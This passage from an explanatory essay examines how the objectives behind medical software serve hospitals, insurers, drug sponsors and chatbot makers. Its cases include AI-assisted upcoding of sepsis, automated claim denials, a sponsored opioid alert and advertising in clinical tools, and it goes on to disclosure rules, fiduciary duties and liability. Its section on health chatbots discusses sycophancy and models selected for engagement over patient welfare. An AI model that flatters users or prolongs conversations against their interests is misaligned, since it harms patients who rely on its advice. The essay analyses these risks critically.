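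Sarah London, the head of the insurer Centene, told investors in September 2025 that something like this was happening. She said that people who came in with a fever suddenly all had sepsis. The Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers analysed their own hospital claims and found about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending that "may be tied to" more aggressive, AI-assisted coding. Reber's company estimates that the effect accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of the roughly 9 per cent rise in employers' health costs in 2026.

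All three have a reason to want the number to be high. Insurers would pay less if regulators or the public came to distrust hospitals' codes, and Reber sells a way to cut employers' costs. It is also hard to tell from claims alone whether a hospital used AI. Reber says only that the billing changes are "consistent with" AI use, and the Blue Cross wording is just as careful.

Hospitals reply that the codes are now more accurate. Providence, a chain of 51 hospitals, told CNA that AI helps it accurately describe the care it gave. HCA Healthcare, the largest listed hospital company in the United States, has described its tools as a response to insurers that refuse and underpay claims. Both replies could be right. Busy doctors do leave conditions out of their notes, and a hospital that records them properly deserves the money. It is documented that hospitals use these tools partly to bring in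 revenue, but the claim that the codes exaggerate how ill patients are is still an allegation.

Treatment records could help show whether hospitals are finding sepsis they used to overlook or have only changed how they code patients. If they are finding more sepsis, the extra patients should be getting the tests and drugs used for it, whereas if only the codes have changed, their care will look the same as before.

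Coding software designed to raise revenue can also distort how other software is evaluated and trained. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have sepsis and 20 of them die. The next year the numbers are the same, but the coding software also labels 50 people with milder infections as having sepsis, and one of them dies. The death rate from sepsis falls from 20 to 14 per cent, though the hospital has saved no additional lives. If the hospital had installed a sepsis warning system that year, the system would seem to have worked. And if developers train the next warning system on these codes, it will learn to associate sepsis with milder illness than the kind that nearly killed Nadia.

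Insurers respond with software that looks for claims to reject. UnitedHealth has said that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, though not all of that would come from disputes with hospitals. Patent filings by its subsidiaries describe technology that could write a request for approval, refuse it, appeal the refusal and review the appeal, though the filings don't show that anyone uses it. Maulin Shah of Providence calls the current situation "AI fighting AI". Patients pay for both sides through their premiums, and neither side's software is designed to help them recover.

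### Drug companies as sponsors

Sometimes drug companies, rather than hospitals or insurers, pay for the software. Practice Fusion sold electronic health records to doctors' offices in the United States and also took money from drug companies that wanted to influence what the doctors saw. An opioid manufacturer paid it nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted doctors to assess patients' pain and offered a list of treatments that included long-acting opioids. In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations into this and other conduct. The US Department of Justice said drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind such alerts, decide which patients would trigger them and, in some cases, write the wording.

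Practice Fusion is the clearest case of a buyer's goal built into medical software, because the company admitted taking kickbacks in exchange for influencing prescriptions. Its pain alert was a simple rule, not sophisticated AI. Because doctors are supposed to ask about pain, the alert would have looked caring to anyone who didn't know who had paid for it. A hospital that tested it by how often doctors responded would have counted each extra prescription as a success.

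Language models would make this kind of influence harder to find. Investigators were able to read Practice Fusion's rule and see which patients triggered it. A language model's sponsor might only need to change which studies the model retrieves first, and the answers would vary from patient to patient. There is no public evidence that a company has done this in a medical product.

OpenEvidence carries drug advertising, and the revenue allows it to be free for doctors, according to a Viewpoint article in the medical journal *JAMA* in June 2026. EBSCO, which quotes the article, complains that drug advertisements appear while a doctor waits for the answer. Some of these tools also let doctors earn credits for continuing education, so the advertising appears beside material that counts towards their training. Medical journals have long had a rule against selling advertisements to appear next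 to articles about the same product. EBSCO publishes a competing reference tool, so it has an interest in recommending products without advertising, but the rule it cites comes from an international committee of journal editors.

Advertising pays for OpenEvidence's answers, but there is no published evidence that it changes them. An advertisement can affect a prescription without changing the answer. Suppose a doctor asks about drugs for an irregular heartbeat, spends ten seconds looking at the name of one in an advertisement, and then reads that it and two others are about equally good. Drug companies presumably wouldn't pay for those ten seconds if they made no difference, even though doctors tend to believe that their training protects them from advertising.

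The advertising model also gives the company a reason to care about some questions more than others. A question about a new cancer drug is worth money to an advertiser, but one about whether to stop a patient's water tablets probably isn't. The company could treat both with equal care, but it earns more by improving its answers to the first.

A doctor in a small rural clinic may be unable to afford a subscription, and she and her patients could still be better off with a free, ad-supported tool that gives good answers than with no tool. To check whether advertising shifts the tool's recommendations towards a sponsor's drug, researchers could give it the same questions before and after the drug company starts advertising.

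### Chatbots that keep people talking

People who consult a chatbot at home may not escape these interests, even though they choose the product themselves. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI count reported in Observer's *What Doctors Really Think of ChatGPT Health and A.I. Medical Advice* (2026). Many of them pay nothing, so the company needs to earn money from them in some other way.

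Owens and Bettelheim report Wachter's view that companies build these chatbots "to be sticky", meaning to keep people engaged, and not necessarily to serve a patient's well-being. This is his judgement of the industry, not a finding about a particular model. A developer could train a model for engagement directly by rewarding longer conversations. A company could also select for engagement unintentionally if it tried two versions of a chatbot and kept the one that more people returned to, even if every training step rewarded accuracy.

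Engagement and patient welfare are often compatible goals. Ruth will return to a chatbot that explains her tablets well. The goals conflict when the best advice would end the conversation. If she writes at midnight that she can't breathe lying down, she needs to call for help, not have a long, sympathetic discussion of her symptoms. The conflict is even clearer with someone who asks for reassurance about a headache every night, because he would count as one of the product's most satisfied users while his fear got worse. The sycophancy that researchers have measured could have the same effect, but it doesn't prove that a company aimed for engagement, because raters who like agreeable answers would also produce it.

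Advertising would strengthen the incentive. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and said they would not influence the answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health. That is a better rule than OpenEvidence's, but it still leaves the company free to use elsewhere what it learns about a person. Alexander Tsiaras, who runs a medical records company, told Observer that he trusts the chatbot companies to protect health data from hackers, but not to restrain their own use of it.

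An outside researcher could detect an advertisement or a change in recommended drugs, but not this kind of selection. Only the company knows which versions it tried, which measure it used to choose between them, and whether anyone checked if the people who stopped using the chatbot had got better.

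## Disclosure, legal duties and loyalty to the patient

People outside a company need to know what its software was built to do before they can hold it to the patient's interest. A useful disclosure for the program that flagged Ruth would fit on one page. It would state that the program predicts whether a patient will return within thirty days, that the hospital phones everyone with a predicted risk above 30 per cent because it has two nurses to make the calls, who paid for the development, and that nobody has tested whether the people it flags do better. Ruth's son could read that page and ask why the program doesn't take sleep and falls into account.

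Publishing the weights given to different outcomes would also help. The designers of a sepsis policy could hardly defend treating 300 ventilator days as equal to one death if they had never disclosed it. It would have been very hard to persuade doctors to accept Practice Fusion's opioid alert if it had included a line about its funding.

Publishing the target is not enough, though. The industry knew that the care-management score predicted spending, but researchers needed patients' health records to show whom the score disadvantaged.

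Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. A busy doctor who sees a "supported by advertising" banner could likewise fail to discount an AI's advice enough.

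### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

The most ambitious attempt at disclosure was a US federal rule called HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software, and Medicare pays providers more if they use certified products. When HHS (2023) announced the rule, more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians used certified software.

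From January 2025, developers of certified records had to supply a 31-item label, often called a model card, for each predictive tool that came with their product. The items included what the tool predicted, whom it was meant for, who had funded its development, how well it worked in outside tests, and references to any study of its effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay. A developer with no such study could state that the information was unavailable, so the rule made missing evidence visible but did not require anyone to find out whether patients benefited.

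The HTI-1 rule was not written for patients. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes functions open to a "limited end-user pool", whose members could edit a tool's description and send feedback on its advice. Developers had to tell the public only how they managed risks. The label also did not cover the threshold a hospital chose after buying the model.

ONC has now withdrawn most of this. Its new rule, HTI-5, appeared in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. But the final rule kept the proposed cuts to the AI label and the removal of the duty to manage a tool's risks. Users of tools based on published evidence rather than prediction must still be able to give feedback, which under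 HTI-1 meant a record of the advice, the action taken and the user's comments. Researchers testing such software would need the same kind of record.

At the proposal stage, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Developers had also reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, since a doctor with eleven minutes for a visit will not read 31 items about a risk score. But a hospital's purchasing committee can read them once on behalf of every doctor there. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members do the purchasing, asked ONC to keep the requirement.

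ONC generally argues for deregulation on the grounds that already widespread features will survive without a mandate. This is probably true of a form for recording family history, which doctors use and would miss. The argument is much weaker for a disclosure that could lose the developer a sale. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts. A chain of 50 hospitals can copy the old requirements into its contract and refuse to buy without them, but a rural clinic will have to take what it is offered.

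According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), ONC has started work on another rule, HTI-6, which may revisit AI oversight, though nobody knows whether that would bring back any disclosure.

### Several options and one default

Wachter proposes that software show several options with their trade-offs, which is a different kind of transparency, aimed at the individual decision. For the man with a week of back pain, the screen might offer waiting, physiotherapy or a scan now, with the chance that each would help, the chance that the scan would find something harmless but worrying, and the price. A hospital that wanted more scans could no longer present the scan as simply the right answer.

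It could still put the scan at the top of the list or fill in the order form. Defaults strongly influence doctors' choices. In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that the University of Pennsylvania's health system had changed its prescribing software so that every prescription was for the generic drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Generic prescribing rose from about 75 to 98 per cent, although doctors had the same choices as before and presumably the same opinions about brand-name drugs.

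That default saved patients money with little or no harm to their health, so defaults can be good for patients. But somebody has to choose them, and that person still has influence even when the alternatives are shown.

Someone also has to decide which options go on the list. Suppose the software offers Ruth's doctor three options for her water tablets: continue, halve the dose or stop. It could describe the trade-offs accurately and still leave out taking the tablets earlier in the day, which might let Ruth sleep. A doctor who thinks she has seen all the options may be less likely to think of another.

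One improvement would be to leave the form blank for any decision that depends heavily on preferences, and to show the options only after the doctor enters what the patient said mattered most. This would add a minute or two to each visit. Hospitals could also publish how often doctors accept the first option on each list, so an outsider could reorder the list and see whether the doctors' choices changed.

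### What loyalty demands of a doctor

A party that discloses its own interests is still free to pursue them. A **fiduciary duty** is stricter. It requires people such as trustees and lawyers, who hold power over someone who has to trust them, to put that person's interests before their own within the relationship. Courts in many American states treat doctors as fiduciaries for at least some purposes.

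The best-known case is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and his doctor soundly advised him to have his spleen removed. The doctor also planned to use the tissue for research, and later developed a valuable cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests, financial or scientific, that could affect his medical judgement, even if they have nothing to do with the patient's health. On that reasoning, a doctor who knows that her software favours scans because the hospital profits from them may have to tell her patients. She can't do so if nobody has told her.

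The duty is weaker when the organisation paying for care also provides it. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), a doctor found an inflamed mass in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen and made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility run by the doctor's group, more than 50 miles away. Her appendix burst before the scan. The group's doctors owned the health plan and shared its profits, so Herdrich argued that it had broken its fiduciary duty under the federal law on employee benefits. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against her on this claim, though she had already won damages for malpractice. The court reasoned that every plan of this type gives doctors some reason to ration care, so a duty that forbade such incentives would abolish the plans.

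Software that mixes treatment advice with cost control is in a similar position. If judges would not impose a duty of undivided loyalty on doctors who own a health plan, they seem unlikely to find that the duty already applies to the plan's software, so legislators would have to create it.

### A duty for the makers of AI

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the most influential proposal of this kind in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that online companies that collect sensitive information and invite people's trust should owe those people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors do. He wrote mainly about search engines and social networks, but a chatbot that asks Ruth about her breathing fits his description better than either.

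Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of these companies already owe a duty to their shareholders, and that a company that earns its money by keeping people online can't be loyal to them without giving up its business. The usual answer is that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come first. That is right, and private hospitals have long had both kinds of obligation. But the objection is a good reason to doubt a vague duty, because a company told only to act in users' "best interests" would decide that more conversation is good for them.

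Specific prohibitions would be easier to enforce. A law could forbid a company that offers medical advice from choosing between versions of its model based on how often people come back, and require it to keep records of its choices. It could also forbid advertisers from influencing which treatments appear. Existing law covers some cases where an outsider pays to influence the software's objective. Prosecutors could pursue Practice Fusion over kickbacks, for example. The law is much less useful when nobody pays a bribe, such as when a hospital tunes its own software to order more of its own scans.

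A duty of loyalty also needs a single beneficiary, and most medical software serves several people. Suppose Ruth's hospital gives her an app that answers her questions, sends summaries to her doctor and updates her readmission risk. She tells it that she has stopped taking her tablets again and asks it not to tell her doctor, because she expects a lecture. Her doctor needs to know, and the hospital wants an accurate risk score. An app loyal to Ruth alone might keep her secret while urging her to talk to someone, but her doctor would then be relying on a summary with a dangerous omission.

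Lawyers deal with conflicts of loyalty by refusing to act for both sides of a dispute. A hospital could similarly use one program to advise Ruth and her doctor, with no instruction to save money, and another to apply the hospital's limits under its own name. The app would have to tell her, before she typed anything, what it would pass on. This would not resolve the conflict over the tablets, but it would at least prevent the hospital from presenting its budget to her as medical advice.

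### Who may refuse care

Rules on insurers are narrower and more definite than a duty of loyalty. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A suitably qualified health professional has to review any refusal of care as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they could use software to help predict how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital, but that they had to reassess the patient before ending coverage and could not rely on the prediction alone.

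Under this rule, if Ruth broke her hip, an estimate of 17 days would not entitle her insurer to stop paying on day 17. But the rule doesn't bind the software's maker, and it doesn't control what the insurer's reviewer has in mind. A reviewer with a target of 17 days could read all of Ruth's notes and find a reason in them to stop paying then.

According to the inspector general's figures, in June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, insurers reversed almost every refusal of nursing facility care that patients appealed. Without comparable earlier figures, it is unclear whether refusals had improved, but the rule clearly had not stopped insurers from refusing care they later accepted was necessary. CMS proposed extra safeguards on insurers' use of AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

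California went further with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and they must open their tools to inspection and periodically review the results.

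The act regulates state-supervised health plans and insurers. It generally does not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that insure their own staff, because federal law largely overrides state rules there. Gene Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, so his family could not have used the act even if they had lived in California.

Little public evidence exists so far on whether the act has changed refusals. It should rule out refusals at one per second, the speed alleged against Cigna, because no doctor can consider a patient's history in that time. But a state inspector would need the time logs to detect such refusals, and an insurer could make its logs look acceptable by leaving each file open for five minutes. Random checks by independent doctors, like those that Medicare's pilot needs, would be a better test.

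Both sets of rules concern only refusals. An insurer that quickly approves a useless back operation has complied with them, although the patient may be worse off.

### What regulators ask of a product

In *Cautious optimism*, a British study, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) observe that regulators typically frame approval of medical AI in terms of safety, clinical performance and efficacy. These criteria do not establish whether patients end up better off, and the main American and European rules address that only partly.

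The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. The guidance explains which software the agency will regulate as a medical device, but doesn't set a standard of benefit. Under a 2016 law, software can fall outside the definition of a device if it advises health professionals, does not analyse images or signals, and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's 2022 guidance had treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The 2026 version relaxes this where only one option is clinically appropriate.

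This weakens a legal incentive to build the kind of tool Wachter wants. It also leaves developers to judge, at least initially, when only one option is appropriate. Frank and Irene had the same 15 per cent risk of arteritis, and a developer who considered only the medical facts might conclude that steroids were the only appropriate option for both.

Regulators review software that counts as a medical device, but most devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are similar to one already on sale. A faulty objective can therefore pass from one product to the next.

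Europe's medical device regulation addresses benefit more directly. It requires evidence of clinical benefit, defined as a positive effect on a person's health, expressed in measurable outcomes that are relevant to patients. The definition also includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a product may qualify by finding more disease, without evidence that the people diagnosed live longer or feel better.

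The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices. The duties cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. None requires proof that patients do better, but the technical file must state "what the system is designed to optimise for". This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring developers to disclose the objective. Developers keep the file for regulators, and patients have no general right to read it. Developers don't have to write it yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and the EU has since delayed them.

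Williams and colleagues, who want a clinical constitution for language models, propose that regulators require **alignment plausibility**. The term comes from biological plausibility, the argument that a treatment works through a known causal pathway. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, would explain how its light signal tracks blood flow. The maker of a medical chatbot would have to show that the chatbot's stated values, training and monitoring after release are all consistent with good results for patients, and provide evidence that the model's behavior matches those values in practice.

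Their proposal responds to the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single set of tests before launch proves little. Regulators have also begun to move in this direction. According to Williams and colleagues, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration has warned that general-purpose models may count as medical devices when people use them for a medical purpose. Their developers must either stop people from seeking health support from them or show that the products are safe for it.

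However, plausible reasoning has often failed to predict results. In the 1980s, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial later found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. A chatbot could likewise follow an admirable constitution and still leave its users lonelier or sicker, so a regulator would need to examine how users fare as well as whether the model conforms to its values.

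Someone also has to pay for evaluating whether healthcare AI helps patients. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) argues that American regulation, payment and business models are disconnected. Regulators and buyers give companies little reason to evaluate products in real use, and gaps in reimbursement push companies to set prices that recover development costs. The paper recommends rigorous evaluation before and after deployment. Payers could enforce this more easily than regulators could, by paying a provisional price until the developer produces results from patients.

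### When the objective itself was wrong

If all these safeguards fail and a patient sues, a malpractice claim depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care, and a product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective. But software with a bad objective may work as its makers intended while the doctor uses it as instructed.

The patient's best argument is usually that the design was defective because a safer one was available. The cost-trained score is a strong example, since Obermeyer and colleagues built a fairer version by changing the label. Causation is harder to prove. If a wrong label keeps 100 people out of a nursing programme that would have cut their hospital admissions from 40 to 30, ten people go into hospital because of the label, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 40 can show only a 25 per cent chance of being one of them, and civil courts normally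 require more than 50 per cent, so all 40 could lose. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance, which would help these patients.

Legal experts told Owens and Bettelheim that malpractice and product liability law are impractical for AI, because a model's performance varies between hospitals and its workings may be opaque. Some would make hospitals responsible for vetting the models they provide, but hospitals often lack the information to do so, and under HTI-5 they lose a legal right to some of that information.

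The doctor is therefore the easiest person to sue. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello about whether it is fair to leave a doctor "holding the bag" when a system fails after twenty correct results in a row have led her to trust it. This seems particularly unfair when the fault is in the objective, which she did not choose and probably could not see. Liability would do more good if it fell on whoever set the objective, whether the developer who picked the label or the hospital that moved the threshold.

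Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so an injured patient can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The patient still has to show a defect and an injury, and Ruth's sleepless nights would probably not count as an injury.

### Patients who helped to change an objective

The remaining approach is to involve patients before anyone sets the objective. Much of what is called participation is more limited. Townsend and colleagues collected the views of 20 people in the United Kingdom, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The discussion used DAISY, a prototype that questions emergency patients on a tablet, measures their vital signs and suggests tests for a clinician to approve. The participants worried about losing control, worse care and exclusion through disability, language or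 cost. They held regulators mainly responsible for dealing with such harms. These warnings are useful, but the participants were discussing a system whose purpose others had already chosen.

The US rule for allocating kidneys, a formula that uses no machine learning, is a better example. David Robinson tells its history in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the 2000s, the experts revising the rule wanted to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most life from it. Their measure, life years from transplant, compared expected survival with and without the organ and counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney. In a simplified version, a 30-year-old who would live 30 years with a transplant or 12 on dialysis gains 30 − 0.8 × 12 = 20.4 years. A 60-year-old who would live 12 years with a transplant or 5 on dialysis gains 12 − 0.8 × 5 = 8 years.

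The planners presented this at a public forum in Dallas in 2007, where patients could respond. The strongest complaint was that older people would lose nearly every comparison, even those who had spent years staying fit for a transplant. After years of further consultation, and legal worries about age discrimination, the planners gave up on maximising life-years. Under the rule that began in December 2014, expected survival matters mainly for the best fifth of kidneys, which go first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest. For most other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily, and it now runs from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list much later.

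In the first year, Black patients received a larger share of transplants, largely because many of them had spent years on dialysis before joining the waiting list. Patients whose immune systems reject most donors' kidneys also received a larger share, while older patients received a smaller one. The planners also accepted fewer total life-years than their original formula was projected to produce, which is a loss to the people who would have lived longer under it.

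Doctors and statisticians drafted this rule, not patients, and the process took about ten years, far longer than a software company would wait. People who can travel to a forum in Dallas are also healthier than many people on dialysis. But the patients who came could see a precise objective, work out how it would affect them and argue against it while it was still a proposal. Ruth's hospital could give patients the same chance on a smaller scale by showing a dozen people with heart failure its proposed label and threshold before it buys the software, and by phoning those too breathless to attend.
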